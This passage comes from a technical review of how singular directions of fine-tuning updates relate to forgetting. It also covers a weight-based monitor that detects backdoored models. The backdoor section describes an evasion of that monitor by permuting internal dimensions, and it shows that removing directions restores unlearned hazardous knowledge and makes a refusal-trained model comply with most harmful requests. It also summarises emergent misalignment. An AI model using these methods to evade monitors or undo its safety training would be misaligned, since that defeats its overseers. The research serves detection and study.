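Abro and Tahir also tested the safety behaviour of six of the models. The repair used no safety data. Each cell lists the results for the original, fine-tuned and repaired models, in that order. The harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, which rates answers to forbidden requests from 0 to 1.

| Model and training task | Harmful requests refused (%) | Safe requests refused (%) | Harmfulness of answers |
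|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Winogrande | 96.0 → 81.0 → 94.5 | 2.8 → 0.8 → 1.2 | 0.016 → 0.016 → 0.010 |
| Qwen, WikiQA | 97.0 → 100.0 → 97.0 | 2.8 → 15.6 → 4.0 | 0.016 → 0.008 → 0.008 |
| Qwen, MedQA | 95.0 → 99.5 → 91.5 | 2.0 → 4.4 → 1.2 | 0.008 → 0.010 → 0.013 |
| Llama, Winogrande | 88.0 → 75.5 → 84.0 | 8.0 → 3.6 → 5.6 | 0.048 → 0.140 → 0.093 |
| Llama, WikiQA | 87.5 → 84.5 → 87.5 | 7.6 → 4.4 → 6.8 | 0.053 → 0.057 → 0.046 |
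| Llama, MedQA | 87.5 → 79.0 → 84.0 | 7.6 → 4.0 → 5.2 | 0.054 → 0.080 → 0.066 |

In the four models that had become less likely to refuse harmful requests, DG-Hard restored between 59% and 100% of the lost refusals. It also removed most of the extra refusals of safe requests in the Qwen model tuned on WikiQA. The harmfulness score recovered only about halfway for the Llama models tuned on Winogrande and MedQA.

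The Qwen model tuned on MedQA is an exception. Fine-tuning raised its refusal rate for harmful requests from 95.0% to 99.5%, and the repair lowered it to 91.5%. The repaired model's answers were also slightly more harmful than those of the original or fine-tuned model. The differences are small, but they show that deleting the bulk doesn't simply return a model to its original behaviour. The safety tests didn't include weight averaging, so they can't show whether the choice of singular values mattered or whether any move back towards the original weights would have worked as well.

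### Comparison with the LoRA result

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that shrinking a strong new direction (an intruder dimension) reduces forgetting in LoRA models, while Abro and Tahir kept the strong directions of full fine-tuning updates and deleted the weak ones. The type of update explains part of this conflict. LoRA updates lack the many small nonzero singular values found in full fine-tuning updates. A rank-16 update to a 4,096-wide matrix has at least 4,080 singular values equal to zero, so its median singular value is zero, which makes the Gavish–Donoho cutoff zero too. DG-Hard would therefore leave the update unchanged. Shrinking intruder dimensions would also do little to a fully fine-tuned model, because it has almost none.

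"Large" also means different things in the two studies. Shuttleworth and colleagues decompose the tuned matrix W₁, so an intruder has to be large compared with the pretrained weights, whereas a spike in ΔW only has to be large compared with the rest of ΔW. Suppose the leading singular values of W₀ are around 20 and the median singular value of ΔW is 0.10. A direction in ΔW with a singular value of 0.5 is a clear spike, but that is one-fortieth of the leading pretrained values, so it can't become a leading direction of W₁. The strong directions that Abro and Tahir kept are therefore probably much weaker, relative to the pretrained weights, than the ones Shuttleworth and colleagues found harmful.

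A recent experiment on adapters also supports the idea that strong directions matter, but here strength is measured in the pretrained matrix. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that train few parameters. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on maths, using three seeds and a learning rate chosen separately for each method, and also tuned an image generator. They then divided each tuned matrix into dominant, intermediate and trailing components by pretrained singular value, and restored one group at a time to its original state.

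Restoring the dominant components reduced forgetting the most for all six methods. In the LoRA-tuned Llama, it lowered the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.025, about half the increase from fine-tuning. Restoring the intermediate components raised the loss by 0.016, and restoring the trailing ones hardly changed it. Li and colleagues report that restoring the dominant components reduced forgetting the most even when it changed the weights less than restoring another group did, so the size of the change can't fully explain the result.

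The repair lowered Llama's maths accuracy by 27 points, but LoRA-tuned Qwen's by only one. The repaired components are the principal directions of W₀ and their fine-tuned versions, whereas intruders resemble no single pretrained direction. The experiment therefore supports the view that forgetting in adapters comes from changes to large directions, but it doesn't confirm that intruders are the cause. It also doesn't contradict Abro and Tahir, because many small components of ΔW can add up to a change in a dominant direction of W.

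The remaining possibility is that both repairs work mainly by moving the weights back towards W₀. The equal-size comparison makes this plausible for full fine-tuning, where averaging repaired about as much as removing the small singular values. The intruder-scaling experiment on LoRA had no equal-size control, so it cannot rule this out.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Nobody in these studies has deleted the spikes from a fully fine-tuned model and kept the bulk. A useful version of this test would compare three models built from the same update: W₀ plus the spikes, W₀ plus the bulk, and W₀ plus the whole update, with all three changes scaled to the same norm. In the Qwen model tuned on Winogrande, the spikes have about 31% of the update's norm and the bulk about 95%, so the bulk would have to be scaled down to about a third of its norm to match the spikes.

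The model with only the bulk should lose the most on old benchmarks if the weak directions are especially harmful, and the model with only the spikes should lose the most if the strong directions are responsible. Similar losses in all three models would mean that the size of the update matters more than its spectrum. A fourth model could replace the bulk with random directions that have the same singular values. If the bulk is noise, this replacement should do about as much damage as the original.

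The same test on LoRA models would require dividing their updates differently, for example into the part that forms intruders and an equally large part that doesn't. The LoRA and fully fine-tuned models should also start with equal accuracy on the new task.

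## Training experiments that restrict where the update goes

Deleting part of a finished model's update shows how the model performs without that part, but not whether it could have learned the new task without it. The rest of the update may have adapted to that part during training, so deleting it can damage a skill the model could have learned another way. Restricting the update during training tests whether the model needed that part. If the restricted model learns the task equally well and forgets less, the unrestricted model's extra forgetting was avoidable.

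Restricting the update to certain directions alters the whole course of training, including the size of the update. If the restricted model forgets less, that doesn't prove that the forbidden directions caused the forgetting in an unrestricted model.

Most of the experiments define regions by the SVD of the pretrained matrix W₀. Training that starts in the principal directions usually causes the most forgetting, and forgetting differs much less among the other regions. The learning rate and the strength of the update can matter as much as its location.

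### Starting in a chosen part of the spectrum

PiSSA and MiLoRA are variants of LoRA that start the adapter from different singular directions. PiSSA uses the directions with the largest singular values, on the theory that they are the most useful for learning a new task, while MiLoRA uses those with the smallest, on the theory that the model's old abilities hardly depend on them. Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026), in *Least but not Last*, generalised the two methods so that an adapter can start from any block of r consecutive singular directions.

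If U, Σ and V contain the singular vectors and values of the chosen block, the method moves that block from the frozen matrix into the adapter:

W₁ = (W₀ − UΣVᵀ) + BA

B starts at UΣ^½ and A starts at Σ^½Vᵀ, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

The block determines only where training starts. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of η and a gradient G for the full matrix, the first change is approximately

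ΔW = −η(UΣUᵀG + GVΣVᵀ)

The first term restricts only its outputs to the block's directions, and the second restricts only its inputs. An adapter that starts far from the principal directions can therefore affect them from the first step.

The size of the step also grows with the singular values in the block. At the same learning rate, training a block with singular values around 20 changes the weights about 20 times as much as training one with values around 1. Adam reduces this ratio to roughly its square root, about 4.5. Blocks compared at one learning rate therefore differ in the size of the update as well as its location.

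### Forgetting across the spectrum

Quercia and colleagues tuned ViT-B, an image classifier pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, on eleven smaller image datasets separately. They used rank-32 adapters, trained for up to 200 passes through the data, and measured how much ImageNet accuracy the model lost. The table gives averages for nine of the datasets, each from four runs:

| Starting block | New-task accuracy | ImageNet accuracy lost (points) |
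|---|---|---|
| Directions 1–32 (PiSSA) | 91.0% | 7.1 |
| 33–64 | 91.2% | 3.7 |
| 65–96 | 91.3% | 3.2 |
| 129–160 | 91.2% | 2.9 |
| 257–288 | 91.3% | 2.8 |
| 513–544 | 91.3% | 3.1 |
| 737–768 (MiLoRA) | 91.1% | 3.9 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 90.8% | 9.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 91.1% | 7.6 |

Quercia and colleagues describe the curve as U-shaped and recommend the middle of the spectrum, but the U is very lopsided. Moving the start from the first 32 directions to the next 32 nearly halves forgetting, while the last block is only about a point worse than the best one. These results are mainly evidence against starting at the very top. New-task accuracy is almost the same for every block, so learning less doesn't explain why some models forgot less.

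To find out why both ends do worse, the researchers expressed the tuned matrix in the pretrained matrix's own axes:

U₀ᵀW₁V₀

Here U₀ and V₀ contain all the singular vectors of W₀. Before fine-tuning, this product is diagonal and its diagonal entries are the pretrained singular values. Afterwards, changes on the diagonal show which pretrained directions became stronger or weaker, and entries off the diagonal show how much the directions have mixed.

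The chosen block changed the most, but directions outside it changed too. Starting at either end of the spectrum changed the first direction more than starting in the middle did. The model relies heavily on that direction. When the researchers deleted pretrained directions one at a time, ImageNet accuracy fell most for the first and steadily less toward the bottom of the spectrum.

Quercia and colleagues then added up the changes, weighting each direction by how much damage deleting it caused. The weighted changes on the diagonal formed a shallow U. A similar analysis of the layers' outputs on 100 ImageNet images gave a deeper U. They conclude that both ends do worse because training there causes unintended damage to the principal directions.

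This analysis covers one model per block and only one of the datasets, and it doesn't explain why training that starts in the bottom directions should damage the top ones. One possible reason is that MiLoRA's adapter starts with very small entries. Adam moves each entry by a similar amount regardless of its size, so training could quickly overwrite the starting directions and leave an adapter closer to ordinary LoRA, which caused more forgetting than any of the blocks. Tracking how long each adapter stays near its starting block would test this.

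### Learning rate and failed runs

The advantage of the middle blocks is less clear in language models. Quercia and colleagues tuned LLaMA-2-7B with rank-128 adapters and measured forgetting by how poorly the tuned model predicted the original model's outputs. A higher score means more forgetting, though even an unchanged model would score above zero.

On maths, PiSSA reached 39.5% accuracy with a forgetting score of 3.3 at its usual learning rate of 0.00002. The middle blocks reached 42.5% to 43.0% with forgetting scores of 3.6 to 3.8, at a learning rate at least five times higher. Their accuracy was higher but they also had slightly more forgetting, so neither choice is clearly better. The results on Python code had the same pattern.

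At the higher rate, PiSSA's maths accuracy fell to 21.3% and its forgetting score rose to 7.2. MiLoRA's maths accuracy averaged 32.0%, and its forgetting score was 5.0. Some of these runs failed because their gradients became extremely large, and the averages include the failed runs.

MiLoRA's accuracy over four runs had a mean of 32.0% and a standard deviation of 21.4, which is what one run at zero and three at about 42.7% would produce. The forgetting scores fit the same pattern, with about 3.6 for the three successful runs. If one run failed this way, the other three did as well as the middle blocks. On commonsense questions, MiLoRA had no such failures at the higher rate, and its accuracy and forgetting were nearly identical to those of the middle blocks.

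At least in this model, the main advantage of updating the middle of the spectrum rather than the bottom may therefore be that training is less likely to fail at a high learning rate. That is useful in practice, but it isn't good evidence that updates in the directions with the smallest singular values erase more knowledge.

### Keeping the update out of the principal directions

PiSSA and MiLoRA allow an adapter to move anywhere after training begins. OPLoRA, the method from Xiong and Xie that preserves the strongest pretrained directions exactly, restricts the adapter throughout training. Let Uₖ and Vₖ contain the top k output and input directions of W₀. The update is

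ΔW = P_L BA P_R

P_L = I − UₖUₖᵀ

P_R = I − VₖVₖᵀ

P_R removes the part of an input that lies along the top k input directions, and P_L removes the part of the adapter's output that lies along the top k output directions. Since P_Rvᵢ = 0 and P_Luᵢ = 0 for each of the top k directions,

W₁vᵢ = W₀vᵢ + P_L BA P_R vᵢ = σᵢuᵢ

W₁ᵀuᵢ = W₀ᵀuᵢ + P_R AᵀBᵀ P_L uᵢ = σᵢvᵢ

These two equations define a singular triple, so the adapter leaves the old directions and their singular values exactly unchanged. Both projections are necessary. With P_L alone, the output for an input along vᵢ would still contain σᵢuᵢ, but the adapter could add other components to it.

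The output-change formula implies that the model's behaviour on old inputs can still change if those inputs lie partly in the unprotected directions. Suppose an old input has length 1 and 90% of its squared length is in the protected directions. The remaining part has length √0.1, or about 0.32. If the update has a singular value of 3 along that part, it changes the output by about 0.95, nearly the input's full length.

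The top k triples also may not remain the top k, because a strong enough update can create a new direction with a larger singular value than theirs. OPLoRA therefore doesn't rule out intruder dimensions, and it could even encourage them by forcing the whole update away from the pretrained matrix's leading directions.

Xiong and Xie tuned LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on commonsense questions, maths and code, and tested each model on three tasks from other areas. When OPLoRA protected the top 128 directions, average accuracy on these tests was 0.4 to 2.0 points higher than with ordinary LoRA in all six cases. The OPLoRA models also learned the new tasks at least as well. After maths training, LLaMA-2 scored 49.4% on GSM8K with OPLoRA and 44.9% with LoRA.

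The results consistently favour OPLoRA, but the differences are small and the paper reports no repeated runs. It also doesn't give scores for the untuned models, so readers can't tell what share of the forgetting OPLoRA prevented. After LLaMA-2's commonsense training, LoRA and OPLoRA with 16 protected directions have identical scores on all three held-out tests, which looks like a copying error.

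PiSSA usually did much worse than OPLoRA, but this comparison is less informative because every method used a learning rate of 0.0002 or 0.0003, at least ten times PiSSA's usual rate. After commonsense training that included HellaSwag, the PiSSA version of LLaMA-2 scored 28% on that benchmark, where guessing gives 25%. That model hadn't learned its own task, so its results show little about how the location of a successful update affects forgetting.

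Xiong and Xie also measured how much of each update affects the principal output directions:

ρₖ = ‖UₖUₖᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

For a random update to a 4,096-wide matrix, ρ₁₂₈ is about 3%. For OPLoRA with 128 protected directions, it was 0.3%, slightly above zero because the researchers used a fast, approximate SVD. Methods with lower values generally forgot less. But the researchers measured ρₖ in only one matrix, from the first layer of LLaMA-2, and compared only six methods, including the PiSSA run at an unsuitable learning rate.

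### Starting with the principal directions in a sequence of tasks

Two recent experiments with sequences of tasks seem to support opposite recommendations about the principal directions. Both measure how much a model forgets from earlier fine-tuning tasks, not from pretraining.

Ahmad, Zheng and Cao (2026), in *On Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Decomposition-Based Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, trained two sizes of ImageNet classifier in turn on birds, satellite images, natural scenes and sports. In the smaller model, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 20.9 points with PiSSA, 14.9 with LoRA and 7.4 with full fine-tuning. In the larger model, it fell by an average of 23.4 points with PiSSA, 2.3 with LoRA and 6.9 with full fine-tuning.

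The learning rate is a less likely explanation here, because Ahmad and colleagues chose a separate rate for each method, and PiSSA's was a tenth of LoRA's. PiSSA also learned the tasks nearly as well as LoRA. Adding the lost accuracy back to the final scores gives the smaller model's average accuracy at its best point on each task, which was about 97% with PiSSA and 98% with LoRA. The researchers suggest that PiSSA disrupts general-purpose directions that many tasks share.

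However, working close to the pretrained weights isn't always harmful. WeGeFT, which builds its updates from the pretrained weights and shares parameters across layers, lost only 7.5 points in the smaller model and 2.9 in the larger one. Its parameter sharing may have helped limit the losses.

Lu (2026), in *ReCoLoRA*, recommends adapting the principal directions first. In the basic version of this method, an adapter starts from the principal directions and initially trains alone. A second adapter, usually with a lower learning rate, then adapts the remaining directions. Lu trained Qwen3-8B on six language-understanding tasks in sequence, with three seeds. Forgetting was 2.4 points with this schedule, compared with 4.1 for LoRA and 4.2 for PiSSA. The comparison is well matched because the three methods had nearly equal average scores at their best points (about 90.5%).

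Lu's other tests suggest that the principal start wasn't the cause of the improvement:

- Replacing it with a random start raised forgetting from 2.4 to 4.6 points, but this version also included an extra mechanism for reallocating rank. With the same mechanism and a principal start, forgetting was 4.7 points.
- Opening all the directions from the beginning raised forgetting to 23 points. The standard deviation across seeds was also 23, so some runs probably failed while others did much better.
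- On Mistral-7B the basic method forgot about as much as LoRA (9.1 points against 9.6), and on Llama-3.1-8B it forgot more (7.2 against 5.3).

Before each task, Lu's final method recomputes the SVD of the current weights, lets the principal part change only slowly, and puts most of the new learning into a new adapter initialized near zero. In a one-seed comparison on Qwen3-8B, this reduced forgetting to 1.4 points, compared with 2.9 for the best of several LoRA ranks. Despite the advice to start with the principal directions, this version partly protects them, which makes it closer to OPLoRA than to PiSSA.

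### Limiting strength instead of direction

Wi and Park cap the singular values of the update, which limits its strength but leaves its directions free. They write the adapter as a product UΣVᵀ, train the entries of Σ directly, and clip any that exceed the cap. A penalty keeps the columns of U and V nearly perpendicular, so the entries of Σ stay close to the adapter's true singular values.

LLaMA-2-7B forgot much less when it was tuned on commonsense questions with the cap. The adapter's largest singular value was 8.7, compared with 21.5 for ordinary LoRA. Perplexity on a collection of books rose from 6.6 to 8.3 with the cap and to 11.4 without it. Accuracy on the new task was also higher with the cap, at 81.0% compared with 77.6%. Like Xie and Alanwar's limits on α, this result shows that researchers can reduce forgetting without choosing a region of the spectrum.

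The cap accounts for only part of the improvement. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on BookCorpus, part of its pretraining data, after fine-tuning on film reviews (SST-2) or paraphrases (MRPC). Accuracy before fine-tuning was 61.6%.

| Adapter | After SST-2 | After MRPC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 32.4% | 3.8% |
| UΣVᵀ form with penalty, no cap | 49.7% | 17.6% |
| UΣVᵀ form with cap, no penalty | 45.7% | 28.3% |
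| Cap and penalty | 51.3% | 32.0% |

After SST-2, most of the gain comes from the new form of the adapter and its penalty, and adding the cap contributes less than two points, whereas after MRPC the cap contributes about half of the gain. LoRA's largest singular value was 12.1 after SST-2 and only 3.4 after MRPC, but the model forgot far more after MRPC, so the strength of the update alone can't explain the difference in forgetting. The two updates presumably affected old inputs differently.

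### Comparing the experiments

The table brings together the main comparisons. "Middle" means the blocks that Quercia and colleagues recommend.

| Study | Model and training | Measure of forgetting | Results | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quercia and colleagues | ViT-B, single image tasks | Points of ImageNet accuracy lost | PiSSA 7.1, middle 2.8, MiLoRA 3.9 | Middle |
| Quercia and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B, maths | Mismatch with the original model's outputs | PiSSA 3.3 at its usual rate; middle 3.6–3.8 and MiLoRA 5.0 at a higher rate | Depends on learning rate |
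| Xiong and Xie | LLaMA-2-7B, maths | Accuracy on three other tasks (higher is better) | PiSSA 46.8%, LoRA 49.6%, MiLoRA 51.1%, OPLoRA 51.7% | Outside the top 128 directions |
| Ahmad and colleagues | ViT-Base, four image tasks in sequence | Points lost on earlier tasks | PiSSA 20.9, LoRA 14.9, WeGeFT 7.5 | WeGeFT, or full fine-tuning (7.4) |
| Lu | Qwen3-8B, six language tasks in sequence | Points lost on earlier tasks | PiSSA 4.2, LoRA 4.1, principal directions first 2.4 | Principal directions, then the rest |
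| Wi and Park | LLaMA-2-7B, commonsense | Perplexity on books | LoRA 11.4, capped 8.3 | Any region, with limited strength |

The image experiments by Quercia and colleagues and the sequence experiments by Ahmad and colleagues and by Lu compare methods with similar new-task performance. In the experiments by Xiong and Xie and by Wi and Park, the methods that forgot least learned at least as much as ordinary LoRA, so weaker learning can't explain why they forgot less. In Quercia and colleagues' LLaMA-2 experiments, accuracy and forgetting varied together, so it is uncertain which region is best.

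In Lu's single-seed tests on Mistral-7B, which are not in the table, forgetting was 2.3 points with PiSSA and 10.5 with LoRA. The PiSSA model had little to forget because it had barely learned the tasks. Its final average score was 52%, compared with 80% for LoRA.

The learning rate explains only part of the disagreement about PiSSA. PiSSA performs reasonably at a low rate and often fails at a high one, but it also caused the most forgetting in Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, which used a rate chosen for it. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from treating PiSSA and Lu's methods as equivalent. They share a starting point, but Lu's methods control when other directions become available or how fast the principal ones can change.

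None of these comparisons holds the norm of the update fixed while changing its region, so the top block's poor results could come from either the importance of the principal directions or the larger steps that training takes there. OPLoRA's small but consistent advantage is some evidence that location matters too, although its projections may also have made the updates smaller.

### Rank alone

Experiments that vary only the rank give conflicting results on whether a low rank protects old abilities. In *An Empirical Analysis of Forgetting in Pre-trained Models with Incremental Low-Rank Updates*, Soutif-Cormerais, Magistri and colleagues (2024) trained an ImageNet classifier on cars, flowers, aircraft and birds in turn. They used ranks from 1 to 32 and merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. In their vision transformer, lower ranks led to less forgetting. But Ahmad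 and colleagues, using LoRA in a similar model, found that forgetting fell steadily as rank rose.

The results may differ because the studies handled adapters differently between tasks. Ahmad and colleagues appear to have trained a single adapter throughout, so at a low rank every task had to use the same few directions. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues started a new adapter for each task, so a low rank didn't force later tasks to reuse earlier directions. They also measured forgetting of ImageNet, which Ahmad and colleagues did not.

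The scaling factor α may matter as well. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed and set α to 2r, so their high-rank updates were probably larger than their low-rank ones. Ahmad and colleagues don't report α. If they kept it constant, raising the rank would have weakened the update along each direction, which could also have reduced forgetting.

Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues also found that the vision transformer mostly forgot ImageNet classes related to the new tasks. This fits the idea that forgetting depends on the overlap between old and new inputs, which the rank of an update doesn't measure.

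Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report in *How Much is Too Much?* that, for language models, LoRA at particular ranks matched or beat full fine-tuning, especially on reasoning tasks. Lu compared LoRA at ranks 64, 128 and 256 on four models, and rank 64 gave the best final average on all four.

Lu also tested combining extra rank with protection for earlier tasks, comparing two versions of the method on Llama-3-8B with the same number of trainable parameters. In the first, later tasks could change every active direction in the adapter, and forgetting was 9.0 points. In the second, the directions that earlier tasks had used stayed in the model but were frozen, and forgetting fell to 2.8 points. Final average accuracy also rose from 79.8% to 81.8%. The two versions may have distributed rank differently across layers, but the result suggests that extra rank helps only if new tasks use it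 instead of overwriting what earlier tasks learned.

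## Reading learned and suppressed behaviour from the top singular vectors

The strongest directions of a weight delta often correspond to something the model learned in fine-tuning. Researchers have used them to detect hidden behaviour and to recover knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. Forgetting may not happen along the same directions, however, and one attempt to prevent it by blocking a single direction failed.

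### Comparing weight directions with activations

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) looked for ways to detect what someone had trained into a published model without seeing the training data. Their main example is a backdoor, which makes a model comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contains a secret trigger. Methods that search a model's activations (its internal vectors) for unusual patterns usually need examples of the trigger, which someone checking the model rarely has.

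Their method needs only the weights before and after fine-tuning and some ordinary conversations:

1. In each layer, compute ΔW for the attention output matrix and the feed-forward output matrix, and take the 20 strongest output directions of each.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations, and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the activations after that layer.
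3. Flag a new conversation if the similarity for any token falls outside the recorded range.

If a trigger produces an input that lies unusually far along one of ΔW's strong input directions v, the activations should move unusually far along the corresponding output direction u. The two distances don't track each other exactly, because other parts of the model can also move the activations along u.

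After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 2t/n, which is 2% for 1,000 directions and 100,000 conversations.

### Detection rates for backdoors

Zhong and Raghunathan tested LoRA and reinforcement learning models that other researchers had published, and trained the fully fine-tuned models themselves.

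| Training | Trigger | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One phrase | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | Two phrases together | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | Any of several phrases | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| LoRA | A statement of the year | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | A topic of discussion | 100% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | One phrase | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two phrases together | 100% | 0.6% |
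| Full fine-tuning | Either of two phrases | 93.3% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | One phrase | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7% result. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to trigger words, such as "2024", that were common in the ordinary conversations. But when they retrained the model with rare trigger words, the rate rose only to 69.7%, so common trigger words can't be the whole explanation.

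The full fine-tuning results are the most relevant to the dispute over strong and weak directions. These updates can have thousands of directions, yet the top 20 in each matrix were enough to detect the backdoor. This fits Abro and Tahir's evidence that the strong directions contain most of what a model gains.

Two simpler methods did worse on the five reinforcement learning models. The first flagged conversations where fine-tuning had changed the activations a lot in any direction. It caught 11.5% to 97.4% of triggered prompts, because safety training had also changed the activations a lot. The second used the singular vectors of W₁ instead of ΔW. It worked perfectly on two models but flagged only 7% of triggered conversations on another, with a false alarm rate of about 10%.

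A flag doesn't show that the model will act on the trigger. In the fully fine-tuned models, the backdoors became reliable at around step 250, but the monitor already flagged every triggered conversation at step 100 in six of the nine runs. The update evidently responded to the trigger before the model reliably misbehaved, so a direction can be evidence of training without controlling the behaviour.

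The method is also vulnerable to attackers who know about it, because they could reorder the model's internal dimensions. This would leave the model's behaviour unchanged but make subtracting the original weights meaningless. However, the resulting weight difference would be suspiciously large.

### Audits of public models

Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the method to three public chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. Another language model then described in at most ten words what each set had in common.

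Some of the descriptions matched differences in behaviour between the models. Emoji appeared in 26 of Qwen's descriptions, one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%, so the match is imperfect. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's training data is public, and about 0.1% of it concerned Midjourney.

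Politics made up 2% to 4% of the OLMo training data but appeared in none of the descriptions for OLMo. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a subject doesn't always change how a model behaves. Many descriptions mention only punctuation or word fragments, and about half or more in each model include the word "multilingual". It's hard to tell how much of this is specific to the strongest singular vectors without the same descriptions for weak ones or random directions. An audit can also miss behaviour that the test conversations never trigger.

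### Erased and suppressed knowledge

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model. If the model then fails questions on the topic, it may have lost the knowledge (erasure) or still have it but be unable to use it (suppression).

To separate the two, Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged directions from the activations as the model ran:

a → a − (a·u)u

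This operation can't add biology facts, so if the model starts answering biology questions correctly, the fine-tuned weights must still contain the knowledge. Abro and Tahir's repair couldn't show this, because it started from the original weights.

Zephyr-RMU is a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers redirected its internal representations of hazardous biology and cybersecurity. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, on multiple-choice questions about both subjects and on two general benchmarks. Random guessing would give about 25% on the first three tests.

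| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 28.8 |
| After unlearning | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 25.1 |
| Directions removed, standard ranges | 39.7 | 31.4 | 56.5 | 24.9 |
| Directions removed, narrower ranges | 56.2 | 34.3 | 57.0 | 25.6 |

Narrowing the normal ranges made the method intervene more often and raised the false alarm rate from 0.9% to 8.5%. The method then recovered 77% of the lost biology score and 39% of the lost cybersecurity score. Most of the biology knowledge was therefore suppressed. The cybersecurity result is less clear because the method changes only the conversations it flags, and with the standard ranges it had flagged just 36% of questions on the unlearned topics.

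A second model had learned to resist harmful requests through a similar change to its representations. Removing its flagged directions and adding a prefix to the answer made it comply with 82% of harmful requests, while a similar prefix attack alone had a success rate of 0%. Here too, the training had suppressed an ability without removing it.

The third model had trained on altered facts about Harry Potter. The monitor flagged 91% of conversations about the books, but removing the directions mostly failed to restore correct answers. Before the removal, the model placed the creature Aragog in a "Harry Huggins" story. Afterward, it named Harry Potter and described a giant intelligent spider, but it gave the wrong author and invented a home planet. Zhong and Raghunathan think this kind of training changed the model's knowledge more deeply. That is plausible, but the failure doesn't prove that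 the original knowledge was erased, since another method might recover it.

The strongest directions accounted for part of the forgetting in Zephyr-RMU, but that model was trained to forget. Forgetting as a side effect may be different. Unlearning was not meant to affect the GSM8K score, but the score fell by 3.7 points, and the intervention restored only 0.5. This is weak evidence, because the monitor may have flagged few of the maths questions.

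### Fast loss and recovery of an old task

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, 2025) used invented facts to separate a model's knowledge from its ability to apply that knowledge. They trained a small language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer. They then taught it to answer questions about some of these people (Task 0), which added no new facts. Task 1 was questions about 20,000 people the model had never encountered.

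Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 of 62,500 steps on Task 1. To test whether the facts had disappeared, the researchers briefly retrained checkpoints of the model on half of the Task 0 questions and tested them on the other half. The retraining data didn't contain the test answers, so correct answers had to come from knowledge the model already had. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the early checkpoints and 96% for the last one.

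Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply what it knows to a particular task, but had kept nearly all of the knowledge. The evidence is strong in this experiment because the researchers controlled every fact the model saw. They found a similar pattern in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, whose safety score fell from 100% to 0% after training on ten examples and returned to about 99% after training on ten refusals, though it's harder to say exactly what LLaMA retained.

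The early drop also occurred with different optimisers and learning rates, though it came later when learning was slower. Forgetting was slight when each new task covered only 20 or 200 people.

### Angles between successive updates

Zheng and colleagues used the SVD to study the first 150 steps. For each of two updates, they kept enough singular directions to cover 99% of the variance. They then projected each direction of one update onto the space spanned by the other's directions, and averaged the angles between the original directions and their projections. A small average means that the updates share a space.

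The first 150 steps of Task 1 used nearly the same space as the Task 0 update. Later steps used a very different space, particularly in the layers nearest the input. Zheng and colleagues infer that the early steps undo the task alignment from Task 0. The angles between these spaces can't show this alone, because an update can share a space with an earlier one without reversing it. The loss is better evidence, since it rose sharply for Task 0 as it fell for Task 1.

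The angles also depend on rank. The activations in this model have 768 dimensions, so a random direction makes an angle of about 30° with a 576-dimensional subspace, but about 72° with a 77-dimensional one. An update that keeps many directions will therefore appear to overlap with almost anything. Zheng and colleagues give no baseline for random updates, so differences in rank may explain part of the pattern.

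Their theory of why the knowledge survives assumes that W₀ᵀΔW = 0, which makes every change in a layer's output perpendicular to all of its possible old outputs. The update would then add a new signal without altering the old one. But if the columns of W₀ span the whole output space, only ΔW = 0 satisfies the condition, so real updates can meet it only approximately.

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether blocking the early change would prevent forgetting. They averaged the direction of the first 150 steps over ten runs, then retrained the model while removing that direction from the gradients. Final accuracy on Task 0 was 13.3% in the best version, compared with 11.2% for ordinary training.

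The likely reason is that many different weight changes can cause the damage. The directions from the ten runs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.4. If another run were equally similar to these ten, removing their average direction would remove only about 35% of its update's energy. Freezing the bottom layers worked better, raising Task 0 accuracy to 44% while the model still learned Task 1. Mixing in 20% of the old data raised it to 77%. In this model, forgetting depended more on which layers changed than on any single direction.

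### Rank-one adapters with broad effects

A rank-one update can change a model's behaviour on many subjects. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on medical, financial and sports examples gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of prompts from other subjects, respectively.

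Turner, Soligo and co-authors (2025) produced the effect with a single rank-one adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. After the training, the share of misaligned answers to eight harmless questions, each asked 50 times, rose sharply.

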